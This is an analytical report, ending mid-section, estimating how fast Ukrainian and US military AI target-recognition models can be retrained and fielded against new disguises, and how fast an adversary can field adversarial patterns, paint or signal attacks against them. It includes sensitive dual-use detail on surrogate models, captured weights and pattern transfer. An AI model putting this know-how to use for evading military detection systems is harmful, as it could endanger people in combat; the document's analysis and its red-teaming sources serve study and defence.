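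LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that the platform receives battlefield data in anonymised form and after a delay, to avoid creating extra risks for soldiers. It doesn't give the length of the delay. A month would hardly matter for teaching a model what a tank looks like. But when the model has to be retrained to recognise a new disguise, every day of delay adds a day to the response time, unless the firm gets video directly from the units that fly its drones.

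The training images also have to resemble what the drone will see. According to CSIS, a manufacturer can ask the Avengers team for footage that matches its drone's altitude, camera type and resolution. That works well for common targets. But in the first days after a new disguise appears, most of the pictures may come from reconnaissance drones flying high overhead, while a strike drone sees the disguised truck from a lower angle as it closes in.

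Foreign firms have extra steps to complete before they can deliver their first model. In September 2026, Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British companies train models inside Avengers Labs, without downloading the data. LB.ua expected the selection to take several weeks, followed by Ukrainian export controls. Each company goes through these steps only once, so they don't delay later updates.

In November 2026 the ministry announced that it would merge the two platforms. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, this should shorten the time it takes to turn combat video into updated guidance software, but the article gives no number of days. The merger's stated purpose, however, was to detect aerial targets.

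Russia may be slower than Ukraine at collecting images. The analyst Kateryna Stepanenko said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Ukraine has an advantage in integrated systems such as DELTA, which AI can learn from, and that Russia was trying to develop one but was behind. If Russia is slower, a disguise on a Ukrainian truck might last longer than the same disguise on a Russian one.

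### Labelling them

Somebody then has to draw a box around each truck and label it. According to CSIS, this work is labour-intensive and the defence ministry lacked the people to do it, so volunteers and private firms helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for them on matters such as image resolution and seasonal changes, and built models that suggest labels for a person to check.

Labelling delays a first model far more than an update. If a person needs 30 seconds to label a frame, 5 million frames take about 42,000 hours, a year's work for about 20 people. An update with 3,000 new frames takes 25 hours, which four people can finish in a day. The 30 seconds and the 3,000 frames are assumptions, and the number of frames a model needs depends on the disguise. But even 10,000 frames would take ten people only about a day.

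### Training and testing

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for sorting drone video with software, provides an old figure for training time. The project started in April 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its software first went to US Africa Command that December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Project Maven AI Program Already Deploying Capabilities* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, as saying "I think we trained that algorithm six times in five days", an average of one round every 20 hours.

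The same number appears in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) and in Breaking Defense (2018), but both apparently covered the same conference talk. The number is one officer's recollection, and he hedged it. It is still plausible. Floyd explained that the team might train a model on data from one region and deploy it in another, so the first days in Africa would have exposed many errors at once. The software also had a "Train AI" button for retraining it as conditions changed.

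Maven released its first set of algorithms in December and the next round in March and April. A team working beside its users could update a model daily, but the programme as a whole took three months or more between releases.

Training has probably become easier since then, and Ukrainian developers keep their models small. In an interview reported in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said that developers had started with the idea of one huge platform for everything but now tailor their datasets to particular sectors of the front and types of drone. This gives them more models to update. A firm with models for five cameras and four sectors would have to run and check up to 20 updates for one new disguise.

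Some suppliers let customers do the retraining. In June 2026 Sightline Intelligence, an American maker of onboard video processors, announced tools that customers can use to add new kinds of target to its models without rebuilding them. The announcement gives no training times, and it advertised a product that Sightline had not yet released.

The engineers then have to test the new version, partly because retraining can make a model worse at finding the old targets. The Avengers team has separate validation images for a quick first check, and a computer can run through thousands of them in minutes. For a new disguise, the engineers must also keep some of the new images out of training, or the test will only show that the model can recognize images it was trained on.

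Flight tests take longer, but most published examples concern new products. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reports that two Ukrainian brigades tested the AURA AI recognition module on the Kolibri 10 drone in combat before the drone went on general sale. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the US Army plans a live flight test in Arizona for its own target recognition software, which it has adapted with feedback from an operational unit. An update to a module that already flies presumably needs much less testing.

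### How often do Ukrainian developers release models?

Public statements are vague. Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, said in 2026 that Ukraine measures its development cycle in days (Interfax-Ukraine, *Brave1 та Airbus підписали стратегічний меморандум про взаєморозуміння для прискорення оборонних інновацій*), but she was announcing a partnership with Airbus and talking about defence technology in general.

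The Dataroom's totals allow a rough estimate. By late November 2026, more than 130 companies had developed over 1,000 interception models there, or nearly eight each. The platform had been open for about ten months, so if every company had joined on the first day, each would have produced a model every five or six weeks on average. Companies that joined later would have had to work faster to match that average. But many of the models were probably experiments that never left the platform.

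In September 2026, over 30 companies were training models on Avengers Labs, but only three products from the platform were in combat use. That number should rise, since the platform had only recently opened to companies. A first product takes much longer than an update. The Fourth Law's guidance module, TFL-1, took nearly two years of engineering before drones carrying it entered mass production, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

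### Approving the new version

TFL-1 also went through codification, which gives a product an entry in NATO's supply catalogue. dev.ua's *Autonomous FPV drone "Lupynis-10-TFL-1" of Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup received NATO codification* reports that both the module and the drone built around it passed. CSIS counts 140 designs and configurations of uncrewed aircraft that Ukraine approved in the first nine months of 2024, about one every two days, though each of them might still have waited months.

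New weights probably don't need to be codified again, because Ukrainian firms could hardly retrain as often as they told CSIS they do if every update required it. The manufacturer most likely decides whether to release them, perhaps together with a trusted unit that flies the new version first. An army could reasonably want more checks for drones that choose their own targets, because retraining that makes a model better at finding disguised trucks may also make it more likely to mistake a civilian van for a military truck.

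### How fast is the US Navy's update loop?

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to pick out mines on the seabed. The Navy started it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. New models used to take about six months to reach the drones.

The unit's own result is three years old and comes from a naval exercise in the autumn of 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97 percent cut in update time, from six months to a few days. Verdict attributes the same "few days" to a DIU blog post. The percentage is consistent with those times, since three percent of six months is about five and a half days.

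Domino, the main software contractor, quotes Commander Eli Ford as saying that during the exercise the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The few days therefore seem to cover most of the retraining cycle. They probably don't include the time to notice a new threat, because the organisers of an exercise usually know what they have put in the water.

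The contractors' figures are less consistent. Defense and Munitions gives two weeks for retraining, down from 12 months, and two weeks for deployment, down from six. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives six days for each. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, the loop takes 28 days on Defense and Munitions' older figures and 12 on Domino's newer ones. If they overlap, it could be as short as the few days the DIU gives. Domino sells the software, so its numbers are probably best cases.

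The Navy has kept paying for the work, which suggests the improvement was real. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a further contract and said the work was expanding beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in 2026. Baird Maritime's *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* reported that the software lets the Navy monitor how models perform in the field, find failures and send out corrections. The DIU's Navy lead told gCaptain that the programme had also halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines.

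At the front, a Ukrainian drone firm would struggle to match the Navy's pace. The Navy's underwater vehicles come back with their data, and the same crew can load the new model before the next dive. The Navy also has far fewer vehicles to update than Ukraine has drones. But Ukrainian firms don't face American accreditation rules, and they work closer to their users. An army without such tools might take closer to six months, the Navy's old figure.

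### Getting the new version onto the drones

A model small enough for a cheap onboard computer might take up some tens of megabytes, which a phone can download in a minute. Installing it on a drone is harder, because most drones cannot receive it on their own. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's software compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand. A drone in a crate keeps whatever its manufacturer loaded, and a drone flying without a link cannot receive a new model in flight.

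A technician can update a stored drone by connecting it to a computer, if the manufacturer allows it. Because firms encrypt their onboard software, a military unit would need the manufacturer's tools or a visit from its staff. This process works well for equipment that soldiers reuse. In early 2026 Ukrspecsystems used a software update alone to improve the camera picture in fog and at dusk on reconnaissance drones such as the Shark, as Večernji list's *Pogledajte novo modernizirano oružje Ukrajine* reports. The update did not change a recognition model, but an engineer could deliver new weights in the same way.

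Recognition software on a server is the easiest to update. DELTA's detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and a single server update applies to all of them. Analysts would then find the disguised trucks again while most strike drones still carried the old model, and could have pilots attack the trucks with manually flown drones.

Strike drones get new models mainly because they blow up. The army uses up the old ones, and their replacements come from the factory with the latest version. Fleet coverage, the share of drones in use that carry the newest model version, then depends on how many days' supply lies between the factory and the launch site. If that supply lasts *N* days, and units pick drones from it at random while new ones arrive at a steady rate, the coverage after *t* days is

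$$c(t)=1-e^{-t/N}$$

The share of launched drones carrying the new model passes one half after about 0.69*N* days. If units strictly use the oldest drones first, every drone they launch carries the old model until day *N* and the new one after that.

Ukraine doesn't publish *N*, the number of drones in stock. Azhnyuk's forecast of more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026 works out at about 19,000 a day. At that rate, an invented stock of 500,000 drones in depots, vehicles and dugouts would last about 26 days, and half the drones in use would carry the new model after 18. The changeover would be faster in heavy fighting and slower with a larger reserve. An army could also send the newest drones first to the sector where the disguise has appeared.

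This applies only to drones that carry a model. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, but said there was no public target. Euromaidan Press described the same figure as a government plan. By June 2026 the ministry was aiming to put computer vision on every front-line drone as quickly as possible. As the share grows, more drones will need updating and fewer will have a pilot who can do without the model.

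The TFL-1, AURA AI and ZIR modules come from different firms, each with its own model and release schedule, so an adversarial pattern might stop working against one module this month and against another much later.

### A worked timeline

In this hypothetical case, a new disguise appears on trucks on day 0 and one Ukrainian firm responds. The table uses published durations where they exist.

| Step | Days | Where the number comes from |
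|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | Assumed |
| Collecting images | 5 | Assumed, as the delay on battlefield data is unpublished |
| Labelling | 1 | Assumed, 3,000 frames and four people |
| Training | 1 | Sourced, Project Maven's 20 hours per round, from 2017 |
| Testing | 3 | Assumed |
| Approving | 1 | Assumed |
| Sending to factories | 1 | Assumed |
| Reaching half the drones in use | 18 | Calculated from forecast production and an assumed stock |

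The response time is 35 days. The six steps from collecting images to sending out the new version take 12 days, which is within Project AMMO's range of a few days to four weeks. This gives some support for the 12-day total, but not for the time assigned to each step.

The other numbers could be far off. The response time falls to 13 days if somebody notices within two days, the middle steps take six days as in the Navy's exercise, and the stock lasts a week. It rises to 104 days if noticing takes two weeks, the middle steps take four, and the stock lasts 90 days.

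Training takes only one of the 35 days, so speeding it up would barely help. Updating drones that have already left the factory would save much more time. If a tenth of the 500,000 stored drones carry the firm's model and a technician needs ten minutes for each, the work comes to about 8,300 hours, which 200 technicians could finish in just over five days. The response time would then be about 22 days, provided the technicians can get to the drones.

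## How long does it take to make and field a new attack?

An army can probably put improvised paint on several hundred trucks within two weeks if its first guess works. A pattern computed against a recognition model takes closer to six weeks, mostly for materials, labour and outdoor checks. Attacks that consist of code take much less time to field. The US Air Force wants to reprogram its jammers within three hours of meeting a new signal.

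To field an optimised pattern, one side has to learn which detection model the other uses, obtain that model or train a surrogate, design and produce the pattern, test it outdoors, fit it to vehicles and find out whether it worked. A crew that paints stripes by guesswork skips the first half of this work.

### How much does the hiding side need to know?

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network to sort CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, into ten categories such as cars, dogs and trucks, and it classified 73 percent of the images correctly. They then attacked it by slightly changing every pixel, each time with a different amount of knowledge about the model.

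| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers) | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Attacks made with full access to the model lowered its accuracy by only 10 points more than attacks made with no access. A surrogate model was good enough for making attacks even when its architecture and training data differed from the target's.

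The experiment probably understates how much an attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the target model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 images are so uniform that any two models trained on them are much alike. When they blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate a different camera, the attack became 2 points weaker. A truck crew also can't change every pixel in a drone's image. Still, Russian developers could build their surrogate from the same open-source models that Ukrainian developers use. Most of the work would be collecting and labelling images, which the hiding side has to do itself.

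### What does a captured drone give?

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists reverse engineering of hardware, insiders and cyber theft as ways to obtain a military model. They consider full access generally unlikely because military systems have several layers of protection. The drone computer from the Zaporizhzhia petrol station attack had no encryption, so at least some drones in this war have fewer layers of protection.

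The captured weights belong to whichever version the factory loaded. Suppose that the hiding side recovers a drone on the very day the factory switches to a new version. With the 26-day stock of drones assumed in the previous section, the share of launched drones that still carry the captured version after *t* days is

$$e^{-t/26}$$

If the hiding side needs 17 days to get a tested pattern onto its first truck, 52 percent of the drones still carry the captured version at that point. If it needs 37 days to cover half its trucks, 24 percent do. Slow delivery of updates therefore helps the hiding side, because captured weights go out of date only as fast as the old drones are used up. Once those drones are gone, the pattern has to work against a newer version.

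The hunting side could keep spare models to switch to when it learns that one has been stolen. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting their training data into three parts and training a separate model on each, so that an attacker who stole the first would have no special knowledge of the other two. But the models trained on a third of the data scored only 10–12 percent under an attack by someone who knew nothing about them, against 18 percent for a model trained on all of it. A stolen model scores 8 percent, so the switch gains 2 to 4 points after a theft, but splitting the data loses 6 to 8 points against everyone who hasn't stolen anything. Ordinary retraining also replaces the stolen weights, without splitting the data.

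### Computing the pattern

Earlier work by TNO and partners, including the Dutch defence ministry, gives a rough figure for computing time. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020) describes square patches designed to hide aircraft from a model that searches overhead images. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. Newer cards would need less time.

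The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the aircraft, they compared each patch with random noise of the same size. A small patch, a tenth as wide and as high as the box around the aircraft, lowered the score to 37.8 percent, while noise left it at 94.0 percent. A patch twice as wide lowered it to 5.6 percent, but noise of that size also lowered it, to 52.3 percent.

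Constraints that would matter to a soldier made the patches less effective. A patch placed beside the aircraft instead of on top of it lowered the score only to 83.3 percent. A less colourful patch, which people would find harder to spot, was also much weaker. One pattern worked for different types of aircraft, which saves a lot of design work. However, the team pasted all the patches into images and never printed one.

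The 2024 TNO experiment tested whether an attack designed for one distance or a few vehicles also works on others. Van Lier and colleagues used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 m. They trained a model to find the vehicles, then computed a pattern to lay over the whole camera image that changed no pixel by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range. A pattern computed from infrared footage at 1,500 m reduced the model's average precision at the other distances by a mean of 89 percent, while random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1 percent. A pattern computed on two of the vehicles reduced average precision for the other seven by 97 percent in daytime infrared, 87 percent in night-time infrared and 75 percent in visible light.

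The effect mostly disappeared when they moved a pattern to a different camera or time of day, where it reduced the score by only 2 to 42 percent. They had trained a separate model for each of the three conditions, so the results don't separate the effect of a new sensor from that of a new model. In practice, a new sensor often comes with a new model. When Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to many of its small drones in late 2025, even recent patterns designed for daylight cameras would probably have needed replacing.

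An attacker would have to insert this pattern into the camera's data stream by hacking or tampering with the drone, so nobody could paint it on a tank. The experiment gives an upper limit on what white-box access could achieve but provides little evidence about painted patterns.

The side that is hiding might try to save time by copying a published pattern. In a thesis on hiding drones from detection models, Quaranta (2025) tried patches from the literature and found that they had limited effect.

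### Does the pattern survive outdoors?

Many designs that work in digital tests fail outdoors. Zhang and colleagues developed printed patterns assuming full access to three models trained on overhead images, and in digital tests the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. The researchers then fixed the patterns to a Jeep Wrangler and drove it around the high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). The patterns disrupted detection only up to about 100 feet (30 m), where a model might split the Jeep into two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern, and the models detected the Jeep again.

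The number of pixels that an object fills explains the problem. If a camera produces images *W* pixels wide with a field of view of angle θ, an object of length *L* at distance *d* covers

$$n=\frac{L\,W}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Take an 8 m truck, an image 640 pixels wide and a field of view of 60 degrees. The truck covers about 148 pixels at 30 m and only 9 at 500 m, where a pattern one metre wide has shrunk to about one pixel and become a single average colour. A pattern that has to work at long range therefore needs features that are large compared with the truck. A drone that locks on from far away may already be tracking the truck before any fine detail appears.

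Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns might have to be the size of football fields, but they were considering surveillance aircraft up to 250 km away. They also calculated that a pattern that worked on 99 percent of video frames would still let the model find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart look almost identical, so a pattern that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next few.

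Later outdoor tests went somewhat better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed sheets measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 m on car roofs, and long paper strips on the ground around the cars. In simulation the strips did best, cutting the model's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof sheets. Outdoors, viewed from a height of about 40 m, the roof sheets cut confidence by 66 to 80 percent, while the strips cut it by 57 percent in one test and 25 percent in another. The strips probably did worse outdoors because of small errors in placing them, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car.

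At 60 m, the roof sheets cut the model's score for a car to 21, 51 or 75 percent of its normal value, depending on the car and the light. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score 0.19, 0.46 or 0.67, and with a threshold of 0.5 the model would still detect it in the last case. These tests used a few cars and one model, to which the researchers had full access. Even so, a side trying to hide its vehicles would have chosen the wrong layout if it had gone straight from simulation to production, so it can't safely skip the outdoor check to save a few days.

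Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a real car, a Peugeot 307, with printed film. The pattern had raised the YOLOv5 model's miss rate from 29 to 60 percent in simulation, but on the real car it raised the rate from 4 to 17 percent. At dusk, when the camera caught less of the pattern's detail, the miss rate was only 8 percent. The windows and wheels stayed visible, which the researchers think helped the models recognise the car. In 26 photographs taken from a drone, several models misclassified the car as things like a snowboard or a mobile phone. This is promising for hiding from above, but 26 photographs are too few to give a miss rate. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

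### Making the pattern and fitting it to vehicles

Di and colleagues needed about a week to produce the film and install it on the car. They describe wrapping a whole vehicle as extremely expensive, which limits how many rounds of testing a team can afford. They had computed the pattern for a different car, so they also had to stretch it to fit the Peugeot's panels and hide the seams. An army would have to repeat this fitting for each type of truck.

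Improvised attacks avoid nearly all of this. The stripes on Russian trucks needed paint, and the tyres that Russian crews laid on parked bombers were already available. Zhang and colleagues concluded that methods which don't target a neural network are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than optimised patterns.

One of their own tests supports this. They simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes a foot wide that show up as bright spots on radar, and tested them on a model that finds vehicles in radar images. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the model's average precision from 57 to 32 percent, without anyone computing a pattern. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought it back to 56 percent. They add that the bright spots might attract attention and make a crew easier to find.

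The table below compares refresh times for an optimised pattern on film and for improvised paint. It assumes that the hiding side wants to cover 500 of its 1,000 trucks, that 100 people work ten hours a day, and that each truck takes 8 hours of labour to paint or 40 to wrap.

| Stage | Film, days | Paint, days | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the old attack has failed | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
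| Getting the weights or training a surrogate | 5 | 0 | Assumed |
| Computing the pattern | 2 | 0 | 30 hours in Adhikari and colleagues |
| Making it and fitting it to one truck | 7 | 1 | A week in Di and colleagues; paint assumed |
| Checking it outdoors | 3 | 3 | Assumed |
| Fitting it to 500 trucks | 20 | 4 | Calculated from the assumed labour |
| Total | 42 | 13 | |

Computing takes 2 of the 42 days, so a graphics card ten times faster would save less time than hiring a few more people to fit film. The hiding side could also paint the optimised pattern using a printed stencil. This might take almost as little labour as stripes, though painters would probably lose some of the detail.

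### Finding out whether it worked

The table also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. The hiding side usually can't see the output of the drone's model, so it has to judge a pattern by which trucks come back. If drones hit an ordinary truck on 10 percent of its trips and a new pattern halves that rate, the hiding side needs about 220 trips by painted trucks and 220 by plain ones to see a difference of two standard errors. Twenty trucks of each kind, making one trip a day, would take 11 days. By then drones would have hit about 11 painted trucks and 22 plain ones. The result could still mislead if the painted trucks drove on roads with fewer drones.

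A captured drone that still switched on would help test an attack even if its weights were encrypted. Someone could point its camera at a painted truck far behind the front and see whether the software locked on. The drone might be more useful for such tests than as a source of weights.

If an attempt takes *m* days and works with probability *p*, the hiding side needs *m*/*p* days on average to find a pattern that works. When the hiding side is guessing, *p* is low. If *p* is one in four (an invented figure) and it takes 12 days to paint a few trucks and count the losses, the average search takes 48 days. With a captured drone to test against, each attempt takes about 4 days and the average search takes 16. The 13 days for improvised paint then become 25 on average with the captured drone and 57 without it. The hiding side can shorten the search by trying several patterns at once, if it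 has enough trucks.

### Reprogramming a jammer

A radar-warning receiver on an aircraft compares the radar pulses it detects with a stored list of known radars, so the crew knows what is tracking them. Jammers use similar lists to choose a response. When an enemy starts to transmit in a new way, the list has no entry for the signal. The US Air Force calls such a list a mission data file. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, these files help the F-35 fighter tell friend from foe and contain the latest data on enemy tactics.

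Updating the file is similar to retraining a recognition model. An aircraft records the unfamiliar signal, and its unit sends the recording to specialists. They identify the signal, work out how to counter it, write a new file in the format each type of equipment needs, and send it to the units. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that this could take weeks to months during the Cold War because the recording had to travel to a laboratory.

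The Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, partly to speed this up. In September 2023 its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the wing used to update the F-15 and B-52 every quarter and now had a "moonshot" goal of three hours. A later commander, Fenner, described the historical pace as one or two updates a year. They may have been describing different aircraft, but by either account the goal is at least 700 times faster than the old pace.

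By June 2024, Koslov said that more than half of the 70 systems his wing looks after were at or below three hours, according to C4ISRNET. He had just run Rapid Raven, the wing's first internal exercise on the problem. But he was a commander assessing his own unit, and Air Combat Command, the wing's parent organisation, says the exercise concentrated on command and control. DefenseScoop reports that the three-hour goal applies to prioritised threats. Koslov also said in 2023 that his engineers take a while to understand some "wicked threats" (C4ISRNET, 2023). Three hours is therefore probably realistic for a variation on a familiar signal, but optimistic for one that nobody has seen before.

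Some older systems also slow the work because they use decades-old electronics and unusual data formats that require a lot of customization, according to Breaking Defense. Koslov and other specialists said that simply relaxing the rules on classified data can sometimes speed up the process considerably.

The Air Force is also working on the first and last steps of the process, collecting signal data and delivering updates. At an exercise in Alaska in 2023, crews practised pooling signal data recorded by many different aircraft, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. In another test, an E-3G radar aircraft received and processed an electronic warfare update in flight within minutes, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes*. That time covers delivery and installation but not writing the update.

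### Paint against code

Three hours is about a hundredth of the 13 days for improvised paint. The comparison slightly favours code, because the three hours is a goal for prioritised threats on well-funded aircraft, while the 13 days is an estimate for a whole vehicle fleet. Jammer crews in Ukraine also change settings quickly when pilots switch frequency, unless the jammer's hardware can't reach the new one.

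The gap is wide because a file can go to every jammer at once and jammers survive to receive the next one, while repainting takes the same labour each time. Distributing code can also take labour, though. Loading a new model onto 50,000 stored drones at ten minutes each would take about as much work as painting all 1,000 trucks, which is 8,000 hours.

Writing new code quickly helps the side hiding a truck only if that code can reach the drone hunting for it. Jamming does little against a drone that finds the truck with its own camera, so the hiding side has to change what the camera sees.

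### Adversarial signals

Software could matter more where the hunting side uses a model to classify signals. A radio classifier is a neural network that identifies the kind of transmitter that sent a signal, and an army could use one to pick out a command post's radios. The network processes the signal as a list of numbers, as it would an image, so the hiding side can search in the same way for small changes that produce a wrong answer. It can then send the changed signal from equipment it already has, without painting anything. The friendly radio receiving the signal must still be able to decode it, and the signal has to survive noise and distance on the way to the enemy's receiver.

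Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on a related kind of software, which identifies the speaker in an intercepted voice message. Speech is easier to experiment with than military signals, but the results are only indirect evidence about radio classifiers. Without an attack, the software named the right speaker in 82 percent of Mandarin recordings. An optimised attack, which adds static that listeners can't notice, lowered this to 70 percent. Cruder changes did more damage, with ordinary static lowering accuracy to 56 percent and a reduced sampling rate (fewer sound samples per second) lowering it to 32 percent. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 percent did considerable harm, and people couldn't hear the difference.

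The comparison isn't quite fair to the optimised attack, because the team used it against software that identifies speakers, while its designers built it to fool software that turns speech into text. It succeeded every time against its intended target. It was also harder to spot than the crude methods, which left clear statistical traces in the recordings. The hunting side could counter the sampling trick by training its model on recordings at many different rates.

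Computing the attack took roughly one minute for each second of sound, so a ten-second message would take ten minutes. When the team played the altered recordings into a microphone and transmitted them by radio, the noise this added ruined the attack. In a further test with a small software-controlled radio, even the unaltered recordings arrived with too much static for the transcription software to work. A newer method called FAKEBOB, which needs no access to the model's weights, succeeded over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time. However, its designers tested it in a laboratory, and such tests typically put the speaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. Computing a new optimised signal may thus take only minutes, but making it survive a real radio link takes much longer.

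### Testing attacks before the enemy uses them

The side that uses AI to find targets can also make, test and revise attacks on its own models. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme for this called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results don't necessarily show what would happen in a military operation. That doubt led to the programme, and the outdoor tests raise it too.

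DARPA's SABER programme funds red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Through the solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA is seeking tools to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The work includes surveying and selecting attack techniques as well as developing them, which would let a red team adopt new attacks as researchers publish them. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that detect or classify things, and excludes large language models. Tampering with the computer that runs the model also counts as an attack.

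In the previous section's example, the hunting side spent 10 of its 35 days noticing a new disguise and collecting pictures of it. A red team that had already painted that disguise on a truck and photographed it could save most of those days. It would need to repeat this work about as often as the hiding side changes its paint, and it could only prepare for disguises it had thought of.

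## Does an attack on one model version work on the next?

An attack built on one model version often works on the next, depending mainly on how much the model changes. If engineers only continue training the existing weights, most attacks probably keep working. In one well-documented case, retraining from a new random start stopped roughly two thirds of them, but attackers who prepared for this could recover most of the loss. In these blind updates, engineers don't know about the attack and retrain for some other reason, such as snow or a new camera. Retraining on pictures of the attack is a separate and more direct response.

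The survival rate *s* is the share of the attacks fooling version *n* that also fool version *n*+1:

$$s=\frac{\text{attacks that fool both versions}}{\text{attacks that fool version } n}$$

If 100 patterns hide a truck from the April version and 40 of them also hide it from the May version, *s* is 0.4. Patterns that failed against the April version don't count.

Researchers usually measure survival over hundreds of different attacks, while an army might paint one pattern on 500 trucks. With *s* at 0.4, the army has something closer to a 40 percent chance that the pattern still works on all of them than an assurance that 200 will stay hidden. Using several patterns spreads the risk. If five patterns survived or failed independently, the chance that at least one survived would be 92 percent. Patterns computed in the same way probably tend to fail together, so the real chance would be lower.

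### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in random order, so two models trained on the same images end up with very different weights. They still share some weaknesses, because both learn whatever separates trucks from everything else in those images, such as dark wheels under a box. A pattern that breaks up the outline of the wheels should make both worse at recognizing trucks.

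The overlap can be expressed as an angle. A model's gradient *g* is a list of numbers giving the effect of each pixel on the raw truck score *z*. Suppose the hiding side makes a small change of size ε in the direction that lowers the old version's score fastest. The new version's score then falls by about

$$\Delta z \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g_2\rVert\cos\theta$$

where *g₂* is the new version's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If both gradients have the same length, the new version's score falls by cos θ times as much as the old version's.

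A frame from a drone's camera contains about 1.2 million numbers, and in a space that large two unrelated directions have a cosine of about 0.001. An attack built for one model would therefore do almost nothing to another model with unrelated weaknesses. In practice, attacks often transfer between models, and *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found alignment between the models' gradients to be critical for this.

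The truck from the first section has a score of *z* = 1.9, and the detection threshold is *z* = 0. If the cosine is 0.3 (an invented value), a pattern that lowers the old version's score by 4 lowers the new version's by only 1.2. The old version misses the truck, but the new version still detects it with a score of 0.7. A pattern twice as strong lowers the new version's score by 2.4 and hides the truck from both. The formula is only accurate for small changes, but it explains why stronger attacks tend to survive more often.

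Improvised disguises might survive blind updates even better than optimised attacks do. Stripes can fool a model because its training images contain no striped trucks, and retraining from a new random start doesn't add any. This is an inference, because the experiments below all use optimised attacks.

### Continuing from the old weights

The mildest update to a model is a little more training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how well attacks work after a model trains for one to three more epochs (full passes through the training images). They used two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They saved the model after each of the three epochs before the last, and trained three more models the same way from different random starts.

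Attacks built on the earlier epochs scored above 0.93 on both of the team's measures of transfer to the final model. Attacks built on the separately trained models did worse. The team thinks this is because the weights hardly change from one late epoch to the next. But they change drastically early in training, and attacks from that stage tend to be useless later.

A firm in a hurry has good reason to fine-tune, since it takes fewer images and less time than retraining from scratch. Most existing adversarial patterns would also still work afterwards. But 0.93 is probably close to the upper limit. Fine-tuning on thousands of snowy images would change the weights much more than another pass through familiar ones. The models in the experiment were also being trained to resist attacks, unlike ordinary recognition models.

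### A new random start

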